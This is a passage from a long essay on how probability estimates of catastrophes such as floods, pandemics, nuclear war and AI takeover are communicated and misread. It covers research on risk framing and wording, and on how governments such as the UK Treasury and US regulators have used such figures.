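If floods occur at a constant rate, the date of the last one doesn't change the chance of another. But students who saw return periods thought a flood more likely when ten years had passed without one, which the researchers call a "flood is due" effect. Students who saw only letters tended to think a flood more likely if one had just happened. The date least affected the students who saw percentages.

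The researchers worried that the picture or the lack of water depths had skewed the answers, so they ran a second experiment with 803 people recruited through Amazon. The "due" effect was larger, and so was the opposite effect in the group without numbers. The percentage group showed neither effect. They still overestimated the risk, but by less than the other groups, and they were not significantly less concerned for the residents.

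The group with letters had reason to take a recent flood into account, because nobody had told them how often the creek floods and a recent flood is some evidence that it floods often. The group with return periods did not have this reason, because the label already gave them the rate.

The pandemic estimate of 59 years is close to what Grounds and her colleagues tested. It appeared when everyone had just lived through such a pandemic, and the test results suggest that many readers would have felt safe for a while. Gabriel Katul warned against this mistake in the Duke press release.

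The flood experiments apply less directly to nuclear war, because there is no previous one to count from. A reader might count from the date of David Gross's interview and expect war around 2061, or count from 1945 and think one overdue. In the second case, the "due" effect would raise the reader's estimate with every year that passed without a war, although a forecaster who is unsure of the rate should be lowering it. This is a guess about how people would behave, since the flood experiments always supplied a previous flood.

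Percentages can mislead too. In Oleson's article, the hydrologist Richard Vogel warns that people confuse short and long periods, and may mistake a 1% chance of a flood in any year for a 1% chance over a century. The chance of at least one such flood in a century is 63%.

### One trip or forty thousand

People often disregard a small probability even when the loss would be ruinous. The psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein had people play a farm management game in which they could insure against five natural hazards. Each hazard had an average loss of $495 and a premium of $500. Of the players, 73% insured against a 25% chance of losing $1,980, but only 33% insured against a 0.2% chance of losing $247,500, which was enough to lose the farm.

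In *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (1978), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein asked whether people would take a small risk more seriously if it were stated over a longer period. They estimated that one car trip in 3.5 million ended in a death and one in 100,000 in a disabling injury. The average American made about 800 trips a year, or 40,000 in 50 years of driving. Over that many trips, the chance of being killed is about 1% and of suffering at least one disabling injury about 33%.

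The researchers recruited 79 people through the University of Oregon newspaper, gave one group the figures for a single trip and the other the figures for a lifetime of 40,000 trips, and asked about seat belts. Only 10% of the single-trip group thought the information would change how often they wore a seat belt, while 39% of the lifetime group expected to wear one more often. Support for a law requiring seat belts or air bags was 54% in the single-trip group and 78% in the lifetime group.

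Those differences are large, but the groups were given different conclusions as well as different numbers. The single-trip group read that the risk was so small that seat belts were "just not necessary", and the lifetime group read that it was so high that seat belts were "quite important". Some of the effect may have come from being told what to conclude. The sample was also small, so the 24-point gap in support for a law has a margin of error of about 20 points either way. Nobody checked whether the participants went on to wear seat belts, and Slovic and colleagues doubted that the change of attitude would survive thousands of safe trips.

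More recent work on floods presents the calculation without the argument. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) examines how people respond to seeing the chance of a loss over a long period, with flood insurance as a main example. According to the Chicago Booth business school's magazine, one of the experiments indicates that presenting a 1% annual risk of flooding as 10% over ten years could help. A decade might be too short for a rarer flood with an annual risk of 0.1%, because the ten-year risk is still only 1%. The researchers suggest that insurers could describe that risk as an 18% chance over 200 years.

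The suggestion shows how freely a communicator can choose the period a risk estimate covers, since no fact determines which period is right. Gross's 2% a year can also be given as 18% over ten years or 87% over a century, and the seat belt and flood studies both suggest that the figure for the century would worry people more.

A cumulative figure also depends more on the assumption of a constant rate than an annual one does. Chaudhry and her colleagues concede that people may give less weight to a stated probability if they believe the real odds change over time. A changing climate complicates cumulative figures for floods, but changing odds are the main problem with such figures for nuclear war, since Gross based his 2% on the view that the danger had grown.

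The researchers hoped that more drivers would fasten their seat belts and more homeowners would buy insurance, but a private person can do very little about an arms race. The best guide to how cumulative figures might work for a global catastrophe is therefore the seat belt study's question about a law, a single question put to 79 people, most of them students.

### Percentages, odds and words

It is unclear whether people read "1%" differently from "1 in 100" when the estimate is of a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute compared percentages with "1 in X", but it asked people to produce their own estimates, so the comparison does not show how they would read one in a newspaper.

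"1 in 100" and "1%" differ at least logically, because "1 in 100" leaves the reader to work out what is being counted. For seat belts it is trips, and for a medical treatment it is patients. For human extinction there are no hundred Earths to count, and the most natural unit is years. Someone who reads of a "1 in 100" chance of extinction by the end of the century could easily mistake it for an event that happens once in a hundred years, which would be a far higher risk. "1%" probably suggests years less strongly.

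Scientists who distrust precise numbers often use words instead, and psychologists have studied these words thoroughly. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, gives its authors a list of phrases with fixed meanings. "Very unlikely", for example, means a probability below 10%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) showed 13 sentences based on the 2007 IPCC report to 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois. The volunteers used a slider to mark the probability they thought the IPCC's authors meant.

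One group had no guidance, and another could click a button at any time to open the IPCC's table of definitions. The remaining volunteers saw a numerical range beside the phrase in every sentence. The table below gives the median answers, with the first two groups combined.

| Phrase | IPCC's meaning | Median answer, words only in the text | Median answer, words and numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
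| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without numbers in the text, the typical reader did not distinguish "unlikely" from "very unlikely". Including numbers in the sentence modestly reduced the share of answers outside the IPCC's limits, from 53% to 41%. The median answer in the last row was 17%, so more than half of these readers gave an answer above the upper limit printed in front of them.

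Awkward wording may have contributed. In one of the three sentences with "very unlikely", the volunteers had to consider whether heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent". The researchers averaged each person's answers across the three sentences, so a volunteer who lost track of the double negative and answered 95%, but gave 5% for the other two, would have an average of 35%. But Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences with the same phrase, so the wording is unlikely to be the main explanation.

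Another of the "very unlikely" sentences was about an event with no precedent in the modern record, a large, abrupt change in the ocean's overturning circulation this century. People apparently read the phrase there much as they read it in sentences about past temperatures.

The pattern also appears outside Illinois. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a later study with 25 samples, 17 languages and almost 11,000 valid responses. In every sample, people understood the phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Fordham University, where Budescu works, reports that the vast majority took "very likely" to mean around 70%, and that putting numbers beside the most extreme phrases doubled the rate of correct readings.

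Budescu thinks the IPCC's definitions are partly at fault because they are stricter than ordinary usage. He and his colleagues used the American answers to work out new limits for each phrase and tested them on the British and Australian answers. About 40% of those answers agreed with the new limits, compared with 26% for the IPCC's.

Readers who interpret probability phrases as closer to 50% than scientists intend will underrate a danger described as "very likely" and overrate one described as "very unlikely". An official who tries to calm people by calling a catastrophe very unlikely may leave the typical reader thinking that the chance is one in three. Most annual estimates for nuclear war or a severe pandemic are 2% or less. The IPCC's phrase for probabilities below 1%, "exceptionally unlikely", was not among those the volunteers rated.

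The IPCC at least defines its phrases, whereas Paul Christiano's audience had no set definition to consult when he spoke of a "high risk" of an AI takeover. Budescu and colleagues also cite earlier research which found that people read probability words differently depending on how severe the event is, so a phrase might not keep its ordinary meaning when it describes the end of humanity.

### Does a range cost the expert trust?

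Martin Hellman published his estimate of the risk of nuclear war with a tenfold range. Many scientists and journalists hesitate to publish such ranges because they fear that admitting uncertainty will reduce the public's trust in them. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested whether it does in four online experiments with 4,249 people in total, and in a fifth experiment on the BBC News website (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020).

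In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the United Kingdom, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only a single number. Others also saw a range, such as "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000" for unemployment, or read that the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower.

The researchers measured effects in standard deviations, a unit that compares the difference between groups with the usual spread of answers within them. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. Across the four experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 and had no detectable effect on trust in the people who produced it. The vaguer sentence about uncertainty lowered trust in the number by 0.55, more than three times as much as the range did, and lowered trust in its source by 0.21.

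Adding a single word to signal doubt had almost no effect on how certain readers thought a figure was. People who read "an estimated 116,000" thought the figure was as certain as people who read "116,000" did. This is a problem for journalists, who often rely on "estimated" or "around" to signal doubt.

The fourth experiment used migration, a subject that divides the British public. People who disliked immigration trusted the official figure less, but adding a range affected them no differently from anyone else. In the BBC experiment, 1,531 readers of a real article saw the unemployment rate given as 3.9%, as "an estimated 3.9%", or as the estimate followed by "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Readers noticed the uncertainty in the range, and their trust did not fall measurably.

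Forecasts of catastrophe have much wider ranges than official statistics, so these findings may not apply to them. One of the experiments partly addresses this concern because it used a wide range. Participants read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000. The top of that range is nearly 13 times the bottom, a wider spread than Hellman's factor of ten, but trust in the number did not fall significantly. Trust did fall when the range appeared without the central figure or was written as "±99,000".

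The more serious difference is between estimates of the present and forecasts. Van der Bles and colleagues deliberately studied uncertainty about things somebody could in principle count, such as the number of unemployed people. Forecasts are uncertain in another way, and the evidence about them is less comforting. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, a 2023 article, cites a study of estimates of future COVID-19 deaths, in which people who saw a range expressed less general trust in scientists than people who saw a single number. That study's researchers concluded that a range may be more honest but comes "at a cost of eroding public confidence".

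*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review, describes older studies in which people read a government's estimate of an environmental health risk, given as a range. Between 25% and 49% took the range as a sign of honesty and competence, and between 8% and 20% took it as a sign of the opposite. In one of the studies, about 40% thought the government was not telling the truth. An average effect near zero can hide two groups who react in opposite ways, and a forecaster who publishes a range for nuclear war should expect both reactions.

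### What survives a retelling

Most people probably hear about a catastrophe estimate second or third hand. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) studied this process in the laboratory with a version of the game telephone, also known as Chinese whispers. The first person in each of 15 chains spent 18 minutes reading six media articles about triclosan, an antibacterial chemical with disputed side effects. That person then discussed it freely with a second person, who discussed it with a third, and so on. The analysis covered up to ten people in each chain.

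The facts disappeared quickly. In a chain that the researchers present as typical, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information, the second passed on 13 of them, and three reached the end, all distorted. People in the chain added seven new pieces, two of which also reached the end. Although all the chains started from the same six articles, one ended up concentrating on breastfeeding, another on Greenpeace protests and a third on environmental damage.

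Negative statements lasted longer than positive ones. Curves fitted to the number of each at every step imply that about 24% of the negative statements were left by the tenth person, but only 11% of the positive ones. Speakers tended to adjust the message towards their own opinion, and listeners moved a little under halfway from their previous view towards the tone of what they heard. Nobody knew anything useful about triclosan beforehand, so the researchers had to infer people's previous views from their attitudes to chemicals in food and cosmetics.

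Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, repeated the triclosan exercise with written messages and a more frightening subject. Their 154 participants formed 14 chains, half writing about nuclear energy and half about food additives, and each chain began with balanced articles. Over the whole chain, 74% of the opinions in messages about nuclear energy were negative, compared with 65% for food additives. The negative share rose significantly along the nuclear chains but not along the others. However, a direct test found no difference between the two trends, so the experiment only weakly supports the claim that dread speeds up the shift toward negative messages.

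Jagiello and Hills also tried to correct the distortion by splitting each chain in two at the sixth position and giving one of the two people there the original articles as well as the latest message. Of the statements by people who saw the articles, 20% were distorted, compared with 61% for those who did not. But even the people who saw the articles wrote messages about nuclear energy that were still far more negative than those at the start of the chain.

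Other experiments show that alarm does not always spread more easily than reassurance. In *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain ‘Danger’ in network experiments*, participants signalled to each other that they were safe or in danger, and false reassurances spread faster than true warnings. A follow-up, *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger*, found that false reassurances spread further only in the first round, after which warnings overtook them. In *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, Popovic, Bentele and colleagues (2020) gave 146 people another triclosan task and found that what they read concerned those under stress less than it did the others. So a message may become more alarming when people calmly discuss a distant hazard, but less alarming when they think they might be in danger themselves.

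None of these experiments tracked a probability as it passed from one person to the next. The news coverage of Gross suggests that a short number may be passed on more reliably than most facts, since all four reports based on the Live Science interview kept the 2%. But journalists copy from a page, while the people in the triclosan chains had to speak from memory. "Thirty-five years" is easy to remember, but a listener is likely to drop the qualification "half the time it would take longer, if the risk stays the same" in the first conversation.

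### Concern, support for policy, and despair

The most recent evidence on how people's views of AI risk change comes from a survey at a Harvard event on 11 March 2026, described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued for 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI could cause human extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed the same survey before and after the event.

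The median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. People chose from seven broad ranges, so this was a shift of only one range, from the middle of one to the middle of the next. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 participants, 29 raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it.

Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. After about an hour on the question, which specialists have argued over for years, people were also more confident in their answers, especially the newcomers.

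The survey had no control group, and some of this self-selected audience may have felt pressure to give a higher answer after the talk. Kestin and Soares also wrote the paper, so the speaker helped measure the effect of his own talk. They acknowledge the self-selection and the social pressure. The audience heard an hour of argument, so the results cannot show how a number alone would have affected them.

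Views on policy had little room to change, because 93% already agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Afterwards, 96% agreed. The share who agreed strongly rose more, from 73% to 85%. In a 2023 poll of 1,001 American voters, 70% supported the same statement, as did about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

The answers from before the talk also suggest that support does not depend on a very high estimate. Although 93% of participants agreed with the statement, only 57% put the risk at 40% or more, so at least 36% gave a lower figure and still called it a global priority. If that is typical, whether the probability is 10% or 50% may matter less to public support than the forecasters suppose. However, the audience was small and unusual, which makes it hard to generalise from.

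Many people worry that frightening figures lead to despair instead of action, and someone who hears "you have about 35 years" might well conclude that there is no point in trying. The Harvard survey could not detect this, because it didn't ask whether anyone could prevent the outcome. The wording of its probability question told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", so someone could answer 95% and still firmly believe that governments could stop them. The high level of agreement on making the risk a priority is only slight evidence against fatalism, because a person can think that the world should treat a danger as a priority and also be sure that it won't.

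The older research gives more support to a different worry, that people will not engage. In the farm game, two thirds of the players left themselves exposed to ruin because the chance was small. Slovic and colleagues argue that this is partly sensible, since nobody has the time or energy to worry about everything. They also quote a 1969 review of research on fear, which suggested that the worse a consequence sounds, the less likely people may think it is. Someone who reports little concern about a forecast of extinction may be in despair or may not believe it, and researchers cannot distinguish the two by asking only about concern.

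A fairly cheap experiment could separate them. Researchers would randomly assign people to read that the risk of nuclear war is 2% a year, that the median wait is about 34 years, or that the danger is serious, with no number. They would then ask how likely war seems, whether governments could reduce the risk and which policies people would support, and repeat the questions some months later. None of the studies described here did this, so the effect of a catastrophe figure on hope is still mostly a matter of opinion.

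## Estimates that governments took up

Governments use estimates of catastrophe, but seldom the ones that make headlines. Civil servants may build an estimate into a procedure, and it then affects every decision made using that procedure. Politicians and companies may cite an estimate because it supports what they already want to do. Occasionally an official asks for one out of curiosity and does nothing with it.

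### One percent for catastrophe

HM Treasury, the UK's finance ministry, publishes a manual called the Green Book for judging whether public projects are worth their cost. Departments must follow it when they propose significant spending, according to the ministry's web page *The Green Book* (2013, last updated 28 October 2026). Most projects cost money now and bring benefits later, so officials compare the two using a discount rate, which reduces the value of a benefit by a fixed percentage for every year until it arrives.

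Until the October change, the rate was 3.5% a year for the first 30 years. In HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), guidance from February of that year, it is the sum of three parts:

discount rate = pure time preference + catastrophic risk + wealth effect = 0.5% + 1.0% + 2.0%

Pure time preference is society's impatience for good things. The wealth effect reflects the expectation that people will be richer in future, so an extra pound will matter less to them. Catastrophic risk, which the Treasury writes as L, is an allowance for unpredictable risks that officials do not normally include when they assess a project.

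A risk can compound like an interest rate. If there is a 1% chance each year that something will wipe out a project's benefits, a benefit due in 50 years has about a 61% chance of arriving. Multiplying the benefit by 0.61 gives nearly the same answer as discounting it by an extra 1% a year. The calculation assumes that the annual risk stays constant, as Gross's figure of 35 years did.

The Green Book has never been very clear about what the 1% covers. The 2003 edition described events devastating enough to eliminate a project's returns or change them radically, with examples ranging from major wars to new technology that makes an investment obsolete. The February 2026 guidance mentions natural disasters unconnected with the project. It also includes in the 1% a small premium because most projects bring larger benefits when people's incomes are high, which has little to do with catastrophe.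 Yet the same passage describes 1.0% as the value "for the probability of catastrophic risk". Taken literally, that would imply a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe in a century.

In his 2006 review of the economics of climate change for the British government, the economist Nicholas Stern used a much smaller number and explained what it represented. He assumed a 0.1% chance each year that humanity would cease to exist, which comes to about 9.5% over a century (1 − 0.999^100). Stern thought even this looked high, given how long humans have already survived, so the figure is better understood as a modelling assumption than as a forecast. He needed the assumption because he believed that the only good reason to give future people's welfare less weight was that they might not exist.

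The Treasury later adopted part of his argument. For projects with effects beyond 50 years, its February guidance tells officials to repeat the calculation without pure time preference, and cites Stern's view that such impatience is not ethically defensible when it irreversibly transfers wealth from the future to the present. But the repeated calculation keeps the catastrophe term at 1%, ten times the rate Stern used.

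### A benefit 50 years away

Suppose that a flood barrier will produce a benefit worth £1 million in 50 years' time. Under the February guidance, officials discount it at 3.5% for the first 30 years and 3.0% for the remaining 20:

£1,000,000 / (1.035^30 × 1.03^20) = about £197,000

Without the catastrophe term, the rate for the first 30 years falls from 3.5% to 2.5%. The Treasury's other long-term rates imply that every part of the rate shrinks by a seventh after year 30, so the catastrophe term is then about 0.86% and the rate without it is 2.14%. Removing the term raises the present value to about £312,000. The table also gives the result using Stern's extinction rate, with impatience and the wealth effect unchanged.

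| Catastrophe term in the first 30 years | Present value of £1 million in 50 years |
|---|---|
| 1.0%, as in the February guidance | £197,000 |
| 0.1%, as in the Stern Review | £298,000 |
| None | £312,000 |

The Treasury's term removes 37% of the value, and Stern's would remove less than 5%. If the barrier cost £250,000 today and this were its only benefit, it would fail the test with the Treasury's term and pass with Stern's.

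The catastrophe term matters even more for health. Officials discount effects on health and life at 1.5%, leaving out the wealth effect because a year of life does not become less valuable as people grow richer. Catastrophe accounts for two thirds of that rate (1.0%) and impatience for the rest (0.5%). A year of healthy life gained 50 years from now therefore counts as about half a year today. Without the catastrophe term, it would count as nearly 0.8 of a year.

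### The same number with a new meaning

In December 2025, the Treasury asked two economists, Mark Freeman and Ben Groom, to review the discount rate. Their *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026) found that the existing term mixed existential risk, individual mortality and obsolescence "in unspecified quantities". They still recommended keeping the term at 1%, but "with a very different conceptual justification".

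In their version, L is a premium for systematic risk. A typical public project brings larger benefits when the economy is doing well, which is when people need them least, so its uncertain benefits are worth somewhat less than certain ones with the same average. Their theoretical model could justify a premium of 0.5%, answers to their survey suggested closer to 1%, and returns in financial markets implied 1.9%. They settled on 1% after weighing these figures and international guidance, none of which was an estimate of how often a catastrophe happens.

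In the Treasury's original scheme, a higher risk of catastrophe raises the discount rate. HM Treasury explains that a high value of L, the term for this risk, implies that society should consume more in the near term, given the risk of large shocks ahead. Freeman and Groom moved disasters to another part of the formula, where they lower the rate. They subtract 0.5% for rare economic disasters, reasoning that a chance of severe hardship is a reason to save.

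Both arguments can be right, because they concern different disasters. If a catastrophe destroys a project's benefits or kills everybody who would have enjoyed them, investing for the period afterwards is pointless. If people survive but are much poorer, anything put aside for them is worth more to them than it would be to a rich society. An official cannot tell from a single percentage labelled "catastrophe" which kind it represents.

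The distinction matters most for projects meant to protect people in a disaster. The old rule would discount the future benefits of a pandemic preparedness programme partly because of the risk of catastrophe, even though the programme would be most useful in a catastrophe. Freeman and Groom propose a rate of 1.5% for such "social insurance" projects and 3% for ordinary ones, with both rates half a point lower after 30 years. At these rates, a benefit of £1 million in 50 years would have a present value of about £524,000 if it came from a social insurance project and £251,000 if it came from an ordinary one.

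The lower discount rate is hard to extend to extinction. It gives more weight to benefits that arrive when people are poor, but after an extinction nobody would be alive to receive them. Officials would have to estimate the value of everything that extinction would destroy and count preventing that loss as a separate benefit of the project. Freeman and Groom recommend this kind of explicit analysis for the largest and most complex projects.

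The chancellor, John Healey, confirmed the cut from 3.5% to 3% in his October Budget. According to University of York (2026), ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part. The new rate matches Freeman and Groom's total, which is 2% for a risk-free benefit plus 1% for risk. But readers can't tell from the total what the 1% means, because L has the same value under the old and new explanations.

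### Do the people who use it know it is there?

An official can apply the catastrophe term without seeing it. The main text of HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (February 2026 edition) gives the 3.5% discount rate and refers readers to separate guidance for its derivation. That guidance includes a table of discount factors, so an analyst valuing a benefit in year 50 only has to multiply the benefit by 0.1973.

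Specialists may also overlook catastrophic risk. In York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, a November 2026 discussion among health economists, Matthew Taylor names impatience, expected growth in consumption and the declining value of extra consumption among the factors behind the rate. He does not name catastrophic risk, although it was the largest part of the rate for health. His list was not meant to be complete, and he does mention the worry that circumstances might change before a benefit arrives. His colleague Stuart Mealing, who sits on a committee that evaluates treatments for rare diseases, says people outside economics often treat discounting as "a bit of a dry mathematical constant in a spreadsheet".

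One roundtable cannot establish what thousands of civil servants know. But the term affects decisions even if nobody knows about it, which may be why it has lasted for more than twenty years. A minister can approve a railway based on calculations that assume a 1% annual chance of catastrophe, even if they would hesitate to announce that figure.

Officials can also easily overlook a catastrophe in another part of the same calculation. The Green Book suggests that they may express uncertainty with a P90 value, the level that 90% of outcomes fall below. A disaster with a 9% chance of happening during a project's life can leave that value unchanged, however much damage it would do. The Green Book acknowledges this problem, gives a potential pandemic as an example, and says officials should consider such risks "proportionately", but it sets no standard probability for them.

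### Reactors and meteorites

An American estimate made with similar methods attracted too much attention, unlike the Treasury's number. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the Reactor Safety Study, known by its document number, WASH-1400. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the work. His team used fault trees and similar diagrams to trace how failures of pumps, valves and operators could combine into an accident, then estimated how likely each combination was and how many people it might kill.

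The executive summary turned these calculations into comparisons. With 100 reactors in operation, it put the chance of an accident that killed 1,000 or more people at about one in a million per year, the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many. An ordinary reader could easily understand this comparison and would naturally conclude that there was nothing to worry about.

The comparison depended on choices that readers could not easily see. It covered only the very worst accidents and counted only people who would die soon after one, leaving out cancers that would appear years later. It also presented two calculated risks as established facts, though no meteorite or reactor accident on record had killed a thousand people. The study also estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. For 100 reactors that is 0.5% a year, or about an 18% chance of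 at least one meltdown in 40 years. Most meltdowns would kill few people or none, so the 18% is compatible with the one-in-a-million figure, but a newspaper that printed only the 18% would have alarmed its readers as much as the meteorite comparison reassured them.

Supporters of nuclear power preferred the comparison with meteorites. *NRC withdraws Rasmussen summary endorsement* (1979), an article in an engineering journal, describes how people quoted the summary extensively to show that reactors were extremely safe. Rasmussen did so himself in a magazine article in the autumn of 1978. The Environmental Protection Agency had recognized early that the study could be misused. According to NRC records of a meeting about the final report, the agency urged the commission to keep tight control of how its own staff used the study and to document misuse by the public quickly.

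Congressman Morris Udall, chair of the House committee on interior affairs, wrote to the commission with misgivings about the study, particularly its summary. The commission responded in July 1977 by setting up a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis, which reported in September 1978 (NRC 1979).

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not determine whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low. They concluded that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty and that the executive summary described the report poorly. In an interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis said the summary had been part of the report from the start, correcting a suggestion that somebody had added it later. As with the pandemic study of 2021, the misleading summary came from the same source as the careful full version.

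Lewis told the programme that his review group had recommended "much wider use" of the method, to direct research and regulation towards the real weak points in reactors. This doesn't require knowing the total risk. If an engineer underestimates all the failure rates by a factor of ten, the total will be badly wrong, but the ranking of weak points may still be right.

On 18 January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and stated that it no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. The decision was narrower than it sounded. NRC staff told a correspondent that the commission had accepted the Lewis report but had not withdrawn its support for WASH-1400. Nine days after the statement, the headline of Science News' *Reactor-Safety Study Discredited by NRC* (1979) left out this distinction, so the correction reached the public without its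 qualifications, as the original estimate had.

Ten weeks after the commission's statement, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The accident killed nobody at the time, so it did not show that the estimate of one in a million was wrong. Operators' mistakes had made a small loss of coolant worse. The study had given unusual weight to this kind of accident, whereas regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe. The comparison with meteorites is now remembered mainly as an example of how not to explain a risk, but the study's method recovered its reputation. In 1995 the commission adopted a policy of using it more widely in regulation, and it is now a standard tool of reactor safety.

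### The National Risk Register

British emergency planners use probabilities more cautiously. The National Risk Register, the public version of a classified government assessment, helps local authorities, companies and emergency services decide what to prepare for. It places each risk on a grid of likelihood and impact. The 2023 edition has five levels of likelihood: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25%, and above 25%. Each percentage is the chance over a whole period, which is five years for accidents and natural hazards but two years for malicious acts such as terrorism, because attackers' intentions can change quickly.

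The bands suit estimates that are accurate only to an order of magnitude. Hellman's range for nuclear war, 0.3% to 3% a year, becomes about 1.5% to 14% over five years, which spans only two neighbouring bands. The table converts several estimates in the same way. The conversions assume a constant rate, and none of the results is an official score.

| Estimate | Chance in a year | Chance in five years | Band on the register's scale |
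|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war, according to Gross | 2% | 9.6% | 5–25% |
| Pandemic at least as intense as COVID-19 | 1.7% | 8.2% | 5–25% |
| Nuclear war, according to Hellman | 1% | 4.9% | 1–5% |
| Human extinction, as assumed by Stern | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.2–1% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by AI, from a median of 5% in 100 years | 0.05% | 0.26% | 0.2–1% |

The last row is the least reliable, because hardly anyone who worries about AI thinks the danger is spread evenly over a century. If most of the danger fell in the next decade, the five-year figure would be about ten times higher. In 2023 the government's register left AI off the grid and treated it as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge without a likelihood score.

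Each official score applies to a "reasonable worst case", a severe but plausible version of the event that excludes extreme variations planners consider highly unlikely. Planners then estimate the chance of that version. For a pandemic, the 2023 register described an illness that infects half the population and kills about 840,000 people in the UK, and gave it a 5–25% chance within five years. The percentage covers only a pandemic that severe, and a milder one is more likely. The death toll also describes this severe case, not what planners expect if a pandemic comes.

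Reporters and the public have often taken such a scenario for a forecast. In July 2009, during the swine flu pandemic, England's chief medical officer, Liam Donaldson, published planning assumptions with an upper figure of 65,000 deaths. The experts were asking hospitals to prepare for something bad that might not happen, but much of the news led with the 65,000. The official review of the response later put UK deaths at 457, so the experts seemed wrong by a factor of more than 140 to anyone who had read the upper figure as a prediction.

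People can also mistake a worst case for an upper limit, which is more dangerous. In the 2017 register, the scenario for an emerging infectious disease other than pandemic influenza involved several thousand people with symptoms and up to 100 deaths. COVID-19 was such a disease, and it killed more than 200,000 people in the UK. Planners had prepared for mass deaths from influenza, so they erred in how they divided the possibilities into scenarios as well as in the number. In 2024, the official COVID-19 inquiry recommended that the government stop relying on single worst-case scenarios and assess a wider range of scenarios.

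A House of Lords committee had raised similar concerns in *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, published in December 2021. It criticised the government for assessing risks over only two years, for secrecy, and for paying too little attention to unlikely events that would do enormous damage. A short period is especially unsuitable for assessing a growing danger. If the annual probability is small now but will be ten times higher in a decade, a two-year assessment will miss the increase.

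The government replied in March 2022 that it was already reviewing its methods with advice from the Royal Academy of Engineering. The next register extended the period to five years for everything except malicious acts. This was a modest change for the committee's purposes, because any risk below about 0.04% a year still goes into the bottom band, which doesn't distinguish a chance of one in 3,000 from one in 3 million. The top level of the impact scale likewise covers disasters of very different sizes, since it begins far below the death of everyone in the country.

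### A question for everyone in the room

Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, held a series of private forums on AI in 2023. He thought ordinary committee hearings were not enough for the subject, according to *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023). The eighth forum, on 6 December, was about long-term risks and "preventing doomsday scenarios" (Schumer, 2023, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*). There he asked every participant for their p(doom).

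The people Senator Schumer invited were unlikely to agree. The list in his office's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* includes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who has warned about extinction, and Malo Bourgon, chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards the danger as extreme. It also includes Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and a prominent critic of such fears. An average of their answers would have reflected Schumer's choice of guests more than the danger from AI.

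The panellists answered in a closed session, and the press got only an impression of what they said. Schumer told reporters that they had taken a calmer approach than the experts who warn of a threat to civilisation, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*. "Calmer" could mean that everybody said 1% or that several people calmly said 20%. Even a full list of the answers would have been hard to interpret unless Schumer had first specified what counted as doom and by when.

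The numbers also had no obvious use. The first points of agreement in *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (Schumer, 2023) are that AI can be used for good or ill and that open-source competition could help with safety if developers take the right approach. A senator could accept both whether the average p(doom) was 2% or 40%. Asking for p(doom) may still have been worthwhile, since it is a quick way to find out who in a room is worried and to make vague people commit themselves. JD Vance similarly took an interest in *AI 2027* and discussed its argument without using its date.

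Politicians can cite experts' fears without giving a percentage. In a speech in October 2023, shortly before he hosted an international summit on AI safety, British prime minister Rishi Sunak quoted a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives had signed it. The statement gives no probability or time frame, so people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 50% could both sign it. This makes it more useful than any number to a politician who wants to show broad support.

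A legislator who prefers a percentage will probably cite a survey, and the best-known one is by AI Impacts. Its median answers in 2023 were 5% or 10%, depending on the question, so if the legislator gives only the number, listeners can't tell which question it came from.

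## Why officials set most estimates aside

The catastrophe term in the UK's discount rate affects public spending because Treasury rules require officials to use it. No rule requires them to use most estimates of the risk of nuclear war or of losing control over AI, so they can set these aside without explaining why. Nuclear war is the best-documented example.

### The study that Congress ordered

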